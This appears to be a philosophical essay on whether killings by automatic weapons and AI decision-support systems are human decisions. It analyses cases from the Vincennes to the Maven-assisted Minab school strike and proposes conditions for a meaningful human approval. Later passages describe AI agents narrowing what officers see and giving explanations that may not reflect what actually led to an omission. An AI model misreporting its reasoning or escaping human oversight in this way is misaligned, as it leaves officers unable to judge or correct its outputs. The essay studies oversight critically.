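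Davidson discusses a similar case in a footnote. If Jones causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally, then Jones hasn't shot Clifford, and we may or may not want to say that Jones has killed him. We hesitate because Smith made his own decision to shoot. The automatic gun doesn't make decisions, so there is less reason to hesitate to say that the commander killed the victim. Replacing the sentry with a machine makes the death more clearly the commander's act, but it also removes the one person who might have seen that the figure at the line was a child.

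A defender of the argument might require knowledge at the time instead of a decision. Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Hunter, in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that Davidson's views on this were remarkably similar. An officer asleep in a cabin doesn't know that the gun is killing someone. But Davidson requires only that people know what they are doing under some description. He imagines a man making ten carbon copies as he writes, who may be doing this intentionally even though he knows only that he is trying. The officer knew, when activating the gun, that this was an attempt to destroy whatever might attack the ship. Unlike the man with the carbon paper, who is still trying while the copies appear, the sleeping officer is no longer trying, but neither is the bomber.

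### Intending to hit whatever fits a description

The defensible part of premise 1 is the requirement that someone intend to hit that particular target. An intention is particular when it concerns an individual whom the person has picked out, for instance by seeing or tracking them, and general when it concerns whoever or whatever fits a description. One test is whether a different victim would have served just as well. The bomber has failed if the bomb under the car kills a chauffeur instead of the intended victim, but a man who poisons a village well to kill the villagers has succeeded whichever of them drinks first.

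A person can intend to kill a particular individual while having only a description of him. Davidson's example is Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, because he doesn't know that the man is Polonius. Hamlet is wrong about the man's identity, but he means to stab that man, who is a few feet away. An operator who consents to fire at a symbol on a screen may know as little about the target as Hamlet does and still intend to hit that particular target.

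We would usually say that the officer with the automatic gun killed this pilot intentionally, even though the officer had not picked out any particular pilot to kill. The officer intended the gun to destroy any attacking aircraft with the crew inside it, and it destroyed this one as intended. Similarly, a man who leaves a bomb in a crowded market intentionally kills the people it kills, though he had none of them in mind. The British Parliament likewise did not require intent to harm a particular person when it restricted spring guns in 1827. As Bohlen and Burns report, Parliament made it a crime to set one with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser or anyone else who came into contact with it, with an exception for guns that protected a house at night.

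Bratman offers some further support with the example of a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. If he hits the left-hand one, he does so intentionally, since he was trying to. But he can't sensibly have intended to hit it, because he would then have had to intend to hit the other as well, and he knew he couldn't hit both. If Bratman is right, people can hit a thing intentionally without intending to hit it. The example gives only limited support, because the player is aiming at each target and the officer is not aiming at anything.

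Bratman also describes general intentions that cover recurring occasions, such as a policy of always wearing a seat belt. People with such a policy apply it themselves each time and can make an exception when they see a reason to. But a computer applies the officer's general intention, and it can make only the exceptions that somebody has already built in.

The argument establishes less than it was meant to. If premise 1 means only that killing someone as a chosen individual requires a decision about that individual, it is true, and it follows that nobody chose this pilot. But someone may still have killed the pilot intentionally. Whether a general intention is morally enough for killing is a separate question.

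### When the weapon hits something else

The officer who turns on an automatic gun intends to hit attackers, but the gun may shoot down a friendly aircraft that matches its target profile. The officer has then killed the crew unintentionally, much as Davidson's officer sank the Bismarck. But Davidson's officer aimed a torpedo at a particular ship and misidentified it, while the officer with the gun may have had no belief about the friendly aircraft at all. In that case nobody misidentified the aircraft, and any human mistake was an earlier one about what might fly past while the gun was on.

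The same mismatch decided a 1903 Texas case that Bohlen and Burns cite. State law allowed killing to prevent theft at night, and a man had set spring guns to shoot anyone who came to steal his melons, but the guns would fire at anyone who moved the wire. The court held that he took the risk that whoever set off a gun might not be a thief, and that he was responsible to a trespasser who had no criminal purpose.

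Sometimes a weapon hits something that matches neither the intention nor the profile, as when a Phalanx firing at a falling drone killed an officer aboard another ship, the Iwo Jima. People had readied that gun on purpose, so his death still resulted from what they did. If an electrical fault switched on an unattended gun and fired it, there would be no agent.

People may also know in advance that a weapon will hit the wrong things. A commander might activate one beside a path that farmers use, wanting only to stop enemy soldiers. Anscombe considers a similar case in which her man at the pump doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his job for his wages. She concludes that he knowingly but not intentionally supplies the house with poisoned water. Few people would think this excuses him much. An unintended killing may be unforeseeable or fully expected, and the theory of action alone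 is not enough to determine how much blame either deserves.

### An override that comes too late

Many automatic guns have an operator who can stop them. By analogy with Frankfurt's driver, such an operator might be acting even without touching anything. Suppose an operator watches a slow aircraft approach for 40 seconds, with one hand near the override, sees that it is hostile and lets the gun fire. Like the driver, this operator is ready and able to intervene, and by not intervening has arguably decided to fire.

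A fast missile may leave only about three seconds between the first shot and impact. Even an alert operator may then be prepared to intervene but unable to do so effectively, like a driver whose brakes have failed. Bode (2025) says in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that operators of air-defence systems may have only seconds to authorise force, too little time to assess the target critically. An operator who has longer but sees only a radar track has time to intervene but cannot see what the target is.

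If nobody can use the override, the operator has no part in the shot when the weapon fires, but the officer still activated it. Similarly, the bomber could not stop the bomb at eight o'clock, but the killing was still his act. Frankfurt's test therefore helps decide whether the operator adds a second human act to the officer's earlier one.

Being ready and able to intervene in something also cannot be enough to make it one's own act. A lifeguard is ready and able to help a swimmer, but the swimming is not the lifeguard's act. Frankfurt's driver is different because the journey is his. Suppose a gun is already in automatic mode when a new operator sits down at the panel, and ten minutes later it shoots down an aircraft. The new operator did not activate the gun. Leaving it on could still be the operator's act if it was deliberate, since Davidson counts standing still as a bodily movement for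 his purposes.

*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises recent attempts to extend Frankfurt's idea to passive, automatic and habitual actions, and recommends Anscombe's approach instead. Her question "Why?" works well when a new operator takes over a watch with the gun already in automatic mode. If the operator is asked why the gun was on and answers that there had been missile attacks that morning, the operator left it on intentionally and shares in the killing. If the answer is "I thought it was on standby", the operator did not intentionally leave it in automatic mode, but may still have done something else wrong.

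### Whether the gun is an agent

Perhaps the gun is itself an agent that kills, and not just a tool. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off course, and when whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. A Phalanx seems to do this when it measures how far its shells are missing by and corrects its aim. Frankfurt did not restrict action to humans, since he thought that a spider walking across a floor guides its own legs. But he required that the agent itself do the guiding, and not just a mechanism inside it. So the corrections alone do not show whether the gun is more like the spider or more like the pupil of an eye, which is adjusted by such a mechanism.

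Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that self-driving cars and military robots have a limited kind of agency. They pursue goals in one area based on representations of their surroundings, within rules and under the supervision of people who can stop them or take over. The Phalanx seems to fit this description too. Its goal is to destroy approaching threats, its radar tracks represent them, the speed settings restrict what it may engage, and an operator can override it. But Nyholm thinks such machines never act independently of humans. They take part in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, and he holds those people responsible.

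The main trouble with this view is that even a thermostat would qualify as an agent. It has a target temperature and a reading of the room, works within set limits, and gives way when someone turns it off. Nyholm can reply that a self-driving car represents its surroundings in far more detail, and that agency comes in degrees. But more detail doesn't by itself enable a machine to act for reasons. The Phalanx can only compare readings with conditions, while the sentry at the line can ask whether the order makes sense when the person crossing is a child.

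Even if the gun has agency in Nyholm's sense, the officer can still have killed the pilot. We hesitated to say the commander did the killing because the sentry could understand the order and refuse it. Supervised goal-seeking gives us no such reason to hesitate. A system that could weigh reasons and decline to fire would be a harder case than a gun that matches speeds and headings.

### Whether people and machines share agency

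Bode instead argues that agency is "distributed" between people and machines. She defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act, and argues that working with AI changes how people exercise it. On this view, agency arises from how the officer and the software work together, not from either alone. She borrows the term "actant" from actor-network theory, a school of social research, where it means anyone or anything that takes part in a process. She doubts that there is a separate machine agency, because people design AI systems and label the data used to train them. She places ways of working with machines along a spectrum, some of which leave more room for human agency and some for machine agency.

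Much of what Bode describes is real. A program may determine which objects an officer sees and how urgent they look, and it may take its data from other programs that the officer knows nothing about. An account that began when the officer pressed the button would miss most of this. But taking part in a process is different from acting. When the Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to the Missouri's chaff, the chaff and the Jarrett's electricity supply both took part in what happened, though neither had any share in deciding to fire. We can say that the software influences what the officer knows and can choose without saying that it shares in the choice.

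The spectrum is also hard to reconcile with Bode's doubts about separate machine agency, since anyone who uses it must be able to tell human agency from machine agency. She could answer that the two ends are simplified types that are useful as a starting point, and she does call the usual contrast between human and machine decision-making "ideal-typical". The more serious problem is that if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, it becomes harder to ask which person could have held fire. Bode wants to be able to ask this, because she insists that people must keep real agency over decisions in war.

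Explaining how several people can share in one killing does not require the idea of distributed agency. The designer chose the target profile, the captain ordered the gun to be ready, and the officer switched it to automatic. Each acted for reasons and could have done otherwise. The software affected what some of them knew and what they could do about it. It probably has the most influence when it proposes a target and an officer only has to accept.

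## When approving a computer's recommendation is a decision

An officer who accepts a proposed target presses a button on purpose, so if the weapon then kills someone, the killing is the officer's act. But the officer may not have decided whether to kill that person. People do many things on purpose without deciding much, as when they agree to a website's terms of use without reading them.

Approving a computer's recommendation is a decision about a target only if the person's assent expresses a judgement about that target. Assent is any act that lets the attack go ahead, such as pressing a button, signing a list or saying yes over the radio. Judgement means forming a view, for reasons, about whether this attack should go ahead. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that people mistakenly assume a human who authorises an attack must be able to assess it, though the software may have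 left that person no basis for assessing it.

### Bombs and bullets that a computer releases

In many attack aircraft, the computer, not the pilot, chooses the moment a bomb drops. The pilot marks a target, follows a steering line on the display and holds down the release button. The computer uses the aircraft's height, speed and heading to work out where a bomb would land, and releases it when that point matches the target. If the pilot lets go of the button before then, the bomb stays on the aircraft. In the Second World War, the American Norden bombsight already released bombs automatically while the bombardier kept the crosshairs on the target.

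Some rifle sights work similarly. The shooter marks a target and squeezes the trigger, but the rifle does not fire until the sight's computer predicts a hit. An American company, TrackingPoint, began selling such rifles to hunters in 2013. Several armies have since bought an Israeli sight called SMASH, mainly to shoot down small drones.

Few people would say that the pilot or the shooter had left the decision to a computer. The computer determines only the moment of release, usually within a few seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target, for reasons that don't depend on the release computer, and can still call off the attack.

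Now suppose that the rifle sight also draws a red box around anything shaped like a man with a gun. The soldier sees only a blur at that distance, so he marks whatever is in the box and squeezes the trigger. He makes the same movements as the first shooter, and the rifle still will not fire without him. But he has decided much less, because he has no view of his own about whether the blur is an enemy.

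### Four conditions

The pilot has several things that the soldier with the red box lacks. An approval counts as a decision about a target only if the person giving it:

1. knows what they are approving;
2. has access to grounds for or against it other than the machine's output;
3. has time to weigh those grounds;
4. has a real option to refuse.

Someone can be wrong about the target and still know what they are approving. A captain who shoots down an airliner, thinking it is a fighter, has still decided to shoot down an aircraft. But an officer who approves a list of people to kill, thinking it is a list of people to watch, has not decided to kill anyone. The officer must also know roughly what a recommendation means. "High confidence" might mean only that an object resembles the tanks in a set of training pictures. An officer who thinks it means that an analyst has looked at the object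 has misunderstood what they are approving.

The requirement of separate grounds is the most open to challenge. Without them, an officer will approve a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one, and removing the officer would change only how long the attack takes. Yet people sensibly rely on instruments they can't check. A pilot in cloud trusts the altimeter, and an officer might have equally good reason to trust a system that has been right 99 times in 100.

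An officer who approves a recommendation only because they trust the system has not considered that particular target. Their trust may well be a good reason to follow the system's advice, but it applies equally to every target. The approval then resembles switching a gun to automatic, because the real decision came earlier, when someone chose to rely on the machine. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test is usually in a better position, because she also knows the patient's symptoms and would repeat a test that made no sense.

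The person's grounds for approving a recommendation have to be actually separate from the computer's grounds for making it. Two screens that draw on the same database will both show its errors.

The time a person needs to decide whether to approve a computer's recommendation depends on what they already know about the target, so no fixed minimum number of seconds suits every case. A pilot who studied a target for an hour before take-off may need only a glance to confirm it. Someone seeing a case for the first time must look at the evidence and consider the consequences if it is wrong.

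Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, a man named Black will make Jones do something if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones has made a decision, though he couldn't have avoided the result. Strictly speaking, then, a decision requires only that the person treats refusal as an option and acts for their own reasons. In practice, people rarely keep treating refusal as an option when it isn't one. An officer who knows that each refusal will bring a reprimand, or that a colleague will approve whatever he rejects, will probably soon stop asking himself whether to refuse.

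After cataloguing 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts give a similar list in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They want operators to understand the situation, how the system works and where it is weak, and to be able to scrutinise its output. They add that operators should be able to abort an attack. They do not list time, although they blame the speed of these systems for operators' inability to deliberate. Time should be listed separately because an operator can meet every other condition and still have no time to use that understanding or those abilities.

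Much of the shooting in ordinary wars would fall short of the conditions if we applied them to each soldier alone. A gun crew that fires at map coordinates may know almost nothing about what is there, but the observer who radioed the coordinates can see the place and call off the fire. A team can therefore meet the conditions together, as long as what one member knows reaches someone who can refuse.

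These conditions make a decision possible but do not guarantee one. An officer with an hour to review the list, live video and the freedom to refuse may still sign it without reading it. Like the soldier with the red box, that officer has not judged the targets, but the officer could have.

### The Vincennes: correct data and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar to computers and missiles.

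Aegis tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed along its usual route. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. One of them had also linked the airliner to a radio code that Iranian military aircraft used, probably because he had left his equipment pointing at the airfield, where it picked up a different aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, many of which went out on a military frequency that it could not receive. Rogers authorised the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and less than four minutes after he first heard that it might be a threat.

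The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had misread its data. On the whole, the four conditions support calling Rogers's approval a decision, even though it rested on a mistake that killed hundreds of people. He knew he was approving the destruction of an aircraft. He had his officers' reports, including one that it might be a commercial flight. He had little time, but he used some of it to wait for an answer to the warnings sent to the aircraft. He could also have held fire.

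Rogers had poorer access to the evidence than this suggests. The large screens in the ship's combat information centre showed the aircraft's position and course but not its height. To tell whether it was climbing, someone had to read its height on a smaller display and compare that with an earlier reading. Rogers depended on others to do this during a gun battle, and they got it wrong. The crew would have made a better decision if they had relied more on the computer, or if it had displayed the word "climbing".

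### The Patriots: a minute to approve, and a shot nobody ordered

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission. Both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot's computer had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew approved the shot.

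A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, which limited what they knew about the aircraft around them. They had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

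In a minute, the crew might have been able to check the classification against a wider picture of the sky, but they didn't have one. They could have refused, and nobody else would have fired. But the symbol on the screen represented a missile heading for their own radar, and everything they had learned gave them reason to believe it. They approved the firing, but it is hard to see what judgement about this particular aircraft they could have added.

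Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes how a false track of a ballistic missile appeared on the operators' screens. An officer gave the order to ready the launchers. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched at once, though nobody had ordered it to fire.

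The order to make the launchers ready was deliberate, but the people who gave it and carried it out did not know that it would also release missiles. In effect, they made an activation decision without realising it. More time or a better radar picture would have helped them only if they had also known which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left air-defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In this case, one of the operators' few remaining tasks was to keep track of what the machine would do next.

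### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and Abraham's sources said the main check was that the person was a man.

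The officers also said the army had allowed them to treat Lavender's output as a list of targets after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, suggests that the two accounts could be reconciled if Lavender and a related system, Gospel, were intended as databases for analysts but were used in practice to validate targets, as appears to have happened. Abraham's sources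 were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily establish how widespread the practice was.

If the officers described the check accurately, what they checked was a bigger problem than the 20 seconds they spent on it. Someone who already had a file on a suspect could confirm a good deal in that time. But checking that a target is male reveals a mistake only when the program has marked a woman. However long it took, it would not catch men wrongly marked as fighters. The officer knew that he was approving an attack and could presumably have refused, but he had no basis for distinguishing one man from another.

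On this account, the army made the important decision when it accepted a list that it believed to be about one-tenth wrong. That was a human decision about a method of choosing targets. It resembles setting a target profile and activating a weapon, except that people still had to press something each time. If the military is right that analysts examined each case on separate evidence, their approvals could meet all four conditions.

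### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines information from more than 150 sources for people planning and directing attacks. The United States has used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the system helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

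Officials say that people made the decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs the campaign, described the AI systems as "tools" that assist human experts. He told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that they first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), no available reporting establishes that an AI system chose a target by itself.

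The pace of the attacks makes it harder to know what this authority meant in practice. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calculates that this allows about 86 seconds per decision. The calculation is too simple, since many people worked at the same time and began before the war. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets over several days. That is still fast, but the total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

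On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit one of the targets, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg how the strike happened.

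The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The main American targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff fed the old entry into Maven along with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

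People reviewed this target. Proposed targets normally pass through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. But the officials said that no one from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm looked at the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that targeting staff used satellite pictures that were seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the military's pictures were older or less clear than the report suggests.

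If this account is right, the review failed mainly because the reviewers had no separate grounds for their judgments. They were all checking a claim based on the same uncorrected entry, so adding reviewers did little to make the decision safer. The analyst who had noticed the changes had no part in the approval, and the commanders who could have refused apparently never saw what the analyst had written. A team can't meet the conditions together if the person with the grounds and the person with the power to refuse can't communicate.

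Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

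These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Failing to update a database is a human mistake, and it becomes more dangerous if people later in the process believe a program has checked the entries. Staff who assumed the intelligence was current because Maven gave no warning did not fully know what they were approving, even if the software worked as its makers had promised.

The accounts conflict more sharply over whether anyone received a warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If so, the commanders knew that their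 grounds were weak, could have asked for better ones, and chose to go ahead. That would be a decision in a fuller sense than the staff's mistaken trust in Maven, though it was a decision to risk using old intelligence, not a decision about a school. Both accounts could be true of different people.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, and his view fits everything officials have said. But his remark is about who gave the final approval, not what that person knew. The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but it had still not released them in late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

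### What software can add to a decision

None of these cases shows that people decide better without computers. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data but convinced themselves otherwise. In August 2021, American analysts followed a car in Kabul by drone for hours before a missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts had live video, far more time than a Patriot crew and the power to hold fire, but they still mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged".

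Software can help check the assumptions behind a target. After the strike on Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some. Even a simple comparison with a public map might have alerted someone to the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks of this kind. The War on the Rocks article proposes going further, with an AI system that generates legal, ethical and strategic arguments against each proposed target.

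Speed can also get information to people while it is still useful. An American general credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). A pilot who learns of a missile battery early enough can choose to avoid it. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot battery had received information about friendly aircraft as quickly.

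There is not much evidence yet that these benefits reach civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased when the military introduced Maven, but this does not show that the software was to blame, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024, and since repeated by the Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old for this field, and they concern a different problem from the one in Minab, where anyone with a recent picture could have recognised the building.

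If software reduces hours of preparation to minutes, analysts can use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to approve more targets. Hawkins described the first use. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described something closer to the second when he told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The same program could therefore help to satisfy the four conditions or undermine them, depending on how a headquarters uses that time.

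Lewis thinks whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He may be right if the aim is to reduce deaths over a long campaign. But while checking can improve later recommendations, it doesn't make an officer's unthinking approval of an earlier one a decision.

### When agents choose what the officer sees

Older decision-support software mostly sorted information by conditions set by programmers or learned in training. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can take instructions in ordinary words. Engineers can build an agent by connecting such a model to sensors, databases and other programs. The agent breaks an instruction into smaller tasks, carries them out, checks the results and continues until it appears to have met its goal.

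Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a commander who says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. An AI agent might find that three cameras had picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, and work out which truck is the likeliest. It could also send a drone for a closer look without asking anyone. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Language models already have some role in Maven. Manson's unnamed sources said that Anthropic's Claude had become central to the Iran operation, while officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

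By the time an agent reports to an officer, it has decided many things that staff would once have decided, including what counts as evidence, how much evidence is enough, which sensor to rely on when readings conflict, and when to consult a person. These decisions can also change during an operation. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent has a record that tree shade altered a vehicle's apparent colour, so it has less confidence in the match the next time. Two recommendations might then look identical on the screen but rest on different standards of proof, and an officer who had learned what "probable" meant may not know that its meaning has changed.

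Agents can narrow the options people see as well as the facts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, imagine agents that give analysts a ranked list of targets, with sources, confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system shows that these carry a bomb with a larger blast. The commander and a lawyer can then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

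This is in many ways good decision support, because it gives people reasons and not just a verdict. But a list of ways to strike may not include waiting or sending someone to look. The officer can refuse every option on the screen but may not think of the one that is missing. An agent might also have discarded a report of a family moving in next door because three other reports contradicted it. Nobody will weigh that report unless they know to look for it. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) adds that errors are especially likely to go unnoticed when the output agrees with what the officer already believed.

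Davidovic argues that in such cases human judgement must at least be a key part of the explanation of why a target was hit, and that a human's final approval is not enough. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a policeman told her about the man's gun but left out his alibi. The policeman's selection of facts explains the mistake far better than the prosecutor's signature. Davidovic concludes that if agents make the selection, a human signature at the end is little more than "window-dressing".

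The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Davidovic's. The prosecutor did decide to charge the man. She knew what a charge was, had time to think, and could have declined or asked whether he had an alibi. Her judgement would have been empty only if she had no way of learning about the alibi except through that policeman. Likewise, an officer can make a real decision on an agent's recommendation if the officer can open the original video, phone the unit nearby or ask an analyst who works from other sources. Davidovic is right about an officer who can do none of these things, and the speed and volume of modern targeting make that situation more likely.

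Commanders have always depended on staff to choose what to show them. When a captain leaves out a report, she has judged it unimportant, even if carelessly, and the commander can ask her why. When an agent leaves one out, nobody may have judged it at all. The agent will also give a reason if asked, but that reason may not describe what actually led to the omission.

Villar thinks that people can still judge for themselves when a system only displays the information it has gathered, but not when it generates targets ready for attack. This distinction is useful for simple systems but harder to apply to an agent that summarises 150 sources on one page, because choosing what goes into the summary is already close to recommending. A map with one building marked in red can lead an officer to a target just as a list with that building at the top can.

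Supervising the agents raises the same problem. Davidovic doubts that people could follow their work in real time without another agent's help. A second agent gives the officer separate grounds for a decision only if it draws on different information. One that checked the Minab entry against the same database would have confirmed it, while one that looked at a public map might have found a school. An officer who approves false targets as readily as true ones is only assenting, not deciding. Armed forces could test for this by slipping known errors into the recommendations during exercises and counting how many the officers reject.

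## What experiments show about people who act through machines or on their advice

For decades, psychologists and engineers have given people faulty advice from computers and counted how often they followed it. They have mostly tested students and members of the public, in tasks where nobody could die. The results don't transfer directly to officers at war, but they bear on whether people who could judge a target for themselves will do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An officer with this tendency may approve a bad recommendation despite having the time, information and power to refuse it.

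Other experiments measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome. It can differ from actually doing so.

### Choosing a missile on a computer's advice

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision aid for a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators would be able to redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to pick one of the missiles already in the air before it was too late to divert it.

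The participants were 64 engineering students who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. They worked from a printed table of missiles and targets and circled the missile they would send. Each student solved one problem with the computer's ranking of the three best missiles printed on the table and another without it. For half the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because its formula could not take into account intelligence they had received.

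The students decided much faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate. They also made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. If its accuracy had made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in 40. Cummings and Guerlain caution that this does not establish what caused the mistakes. A problem with conflicting intelligence may be harder, with or without a computer's advice. The students were also choosing a missile for a target somebody else had picked, so none of them had to decide whether to attack.

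The results still worried Cummings and Guerlain enough to change the design. Their next prototype listed the missiles that could reach the target and left out the recommendation.

### Identifying aircraft in a few seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a far larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times. In each of the ten rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or wholly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right about half the time.

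Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. This understates how far they deferred, because recommendations that are right half the time will match a person's first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to change it. If almost all the changes came after a disagreement, respondents changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

How often respondents followed the AI program depended on what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They think people with a little knowledge are the most likely to overestimate what AI can do. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain because only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

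Changing an answer on an algorithm's advice can be the right decision. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, such changes were right about half the time for those who knew least about AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those who knew most. Experience may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them more cautious.

People also deferred to human advisers. They followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the adviser was said to have finished "extensive testing and training", but followed the AI more often when the adviser was said to be still in training.

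The respondents had very little judgement of their own to give up. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear view, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public can stand in for military staff because there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. That is hard to accept because, unlike someone who has spent months learning to recognise aircraft, most of these respondents had no grounds for rejecting a bad recommendation.

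### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. These participants were better at their task, so they had more accuracy to lose by deferring to the AI. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to innocent deaths.

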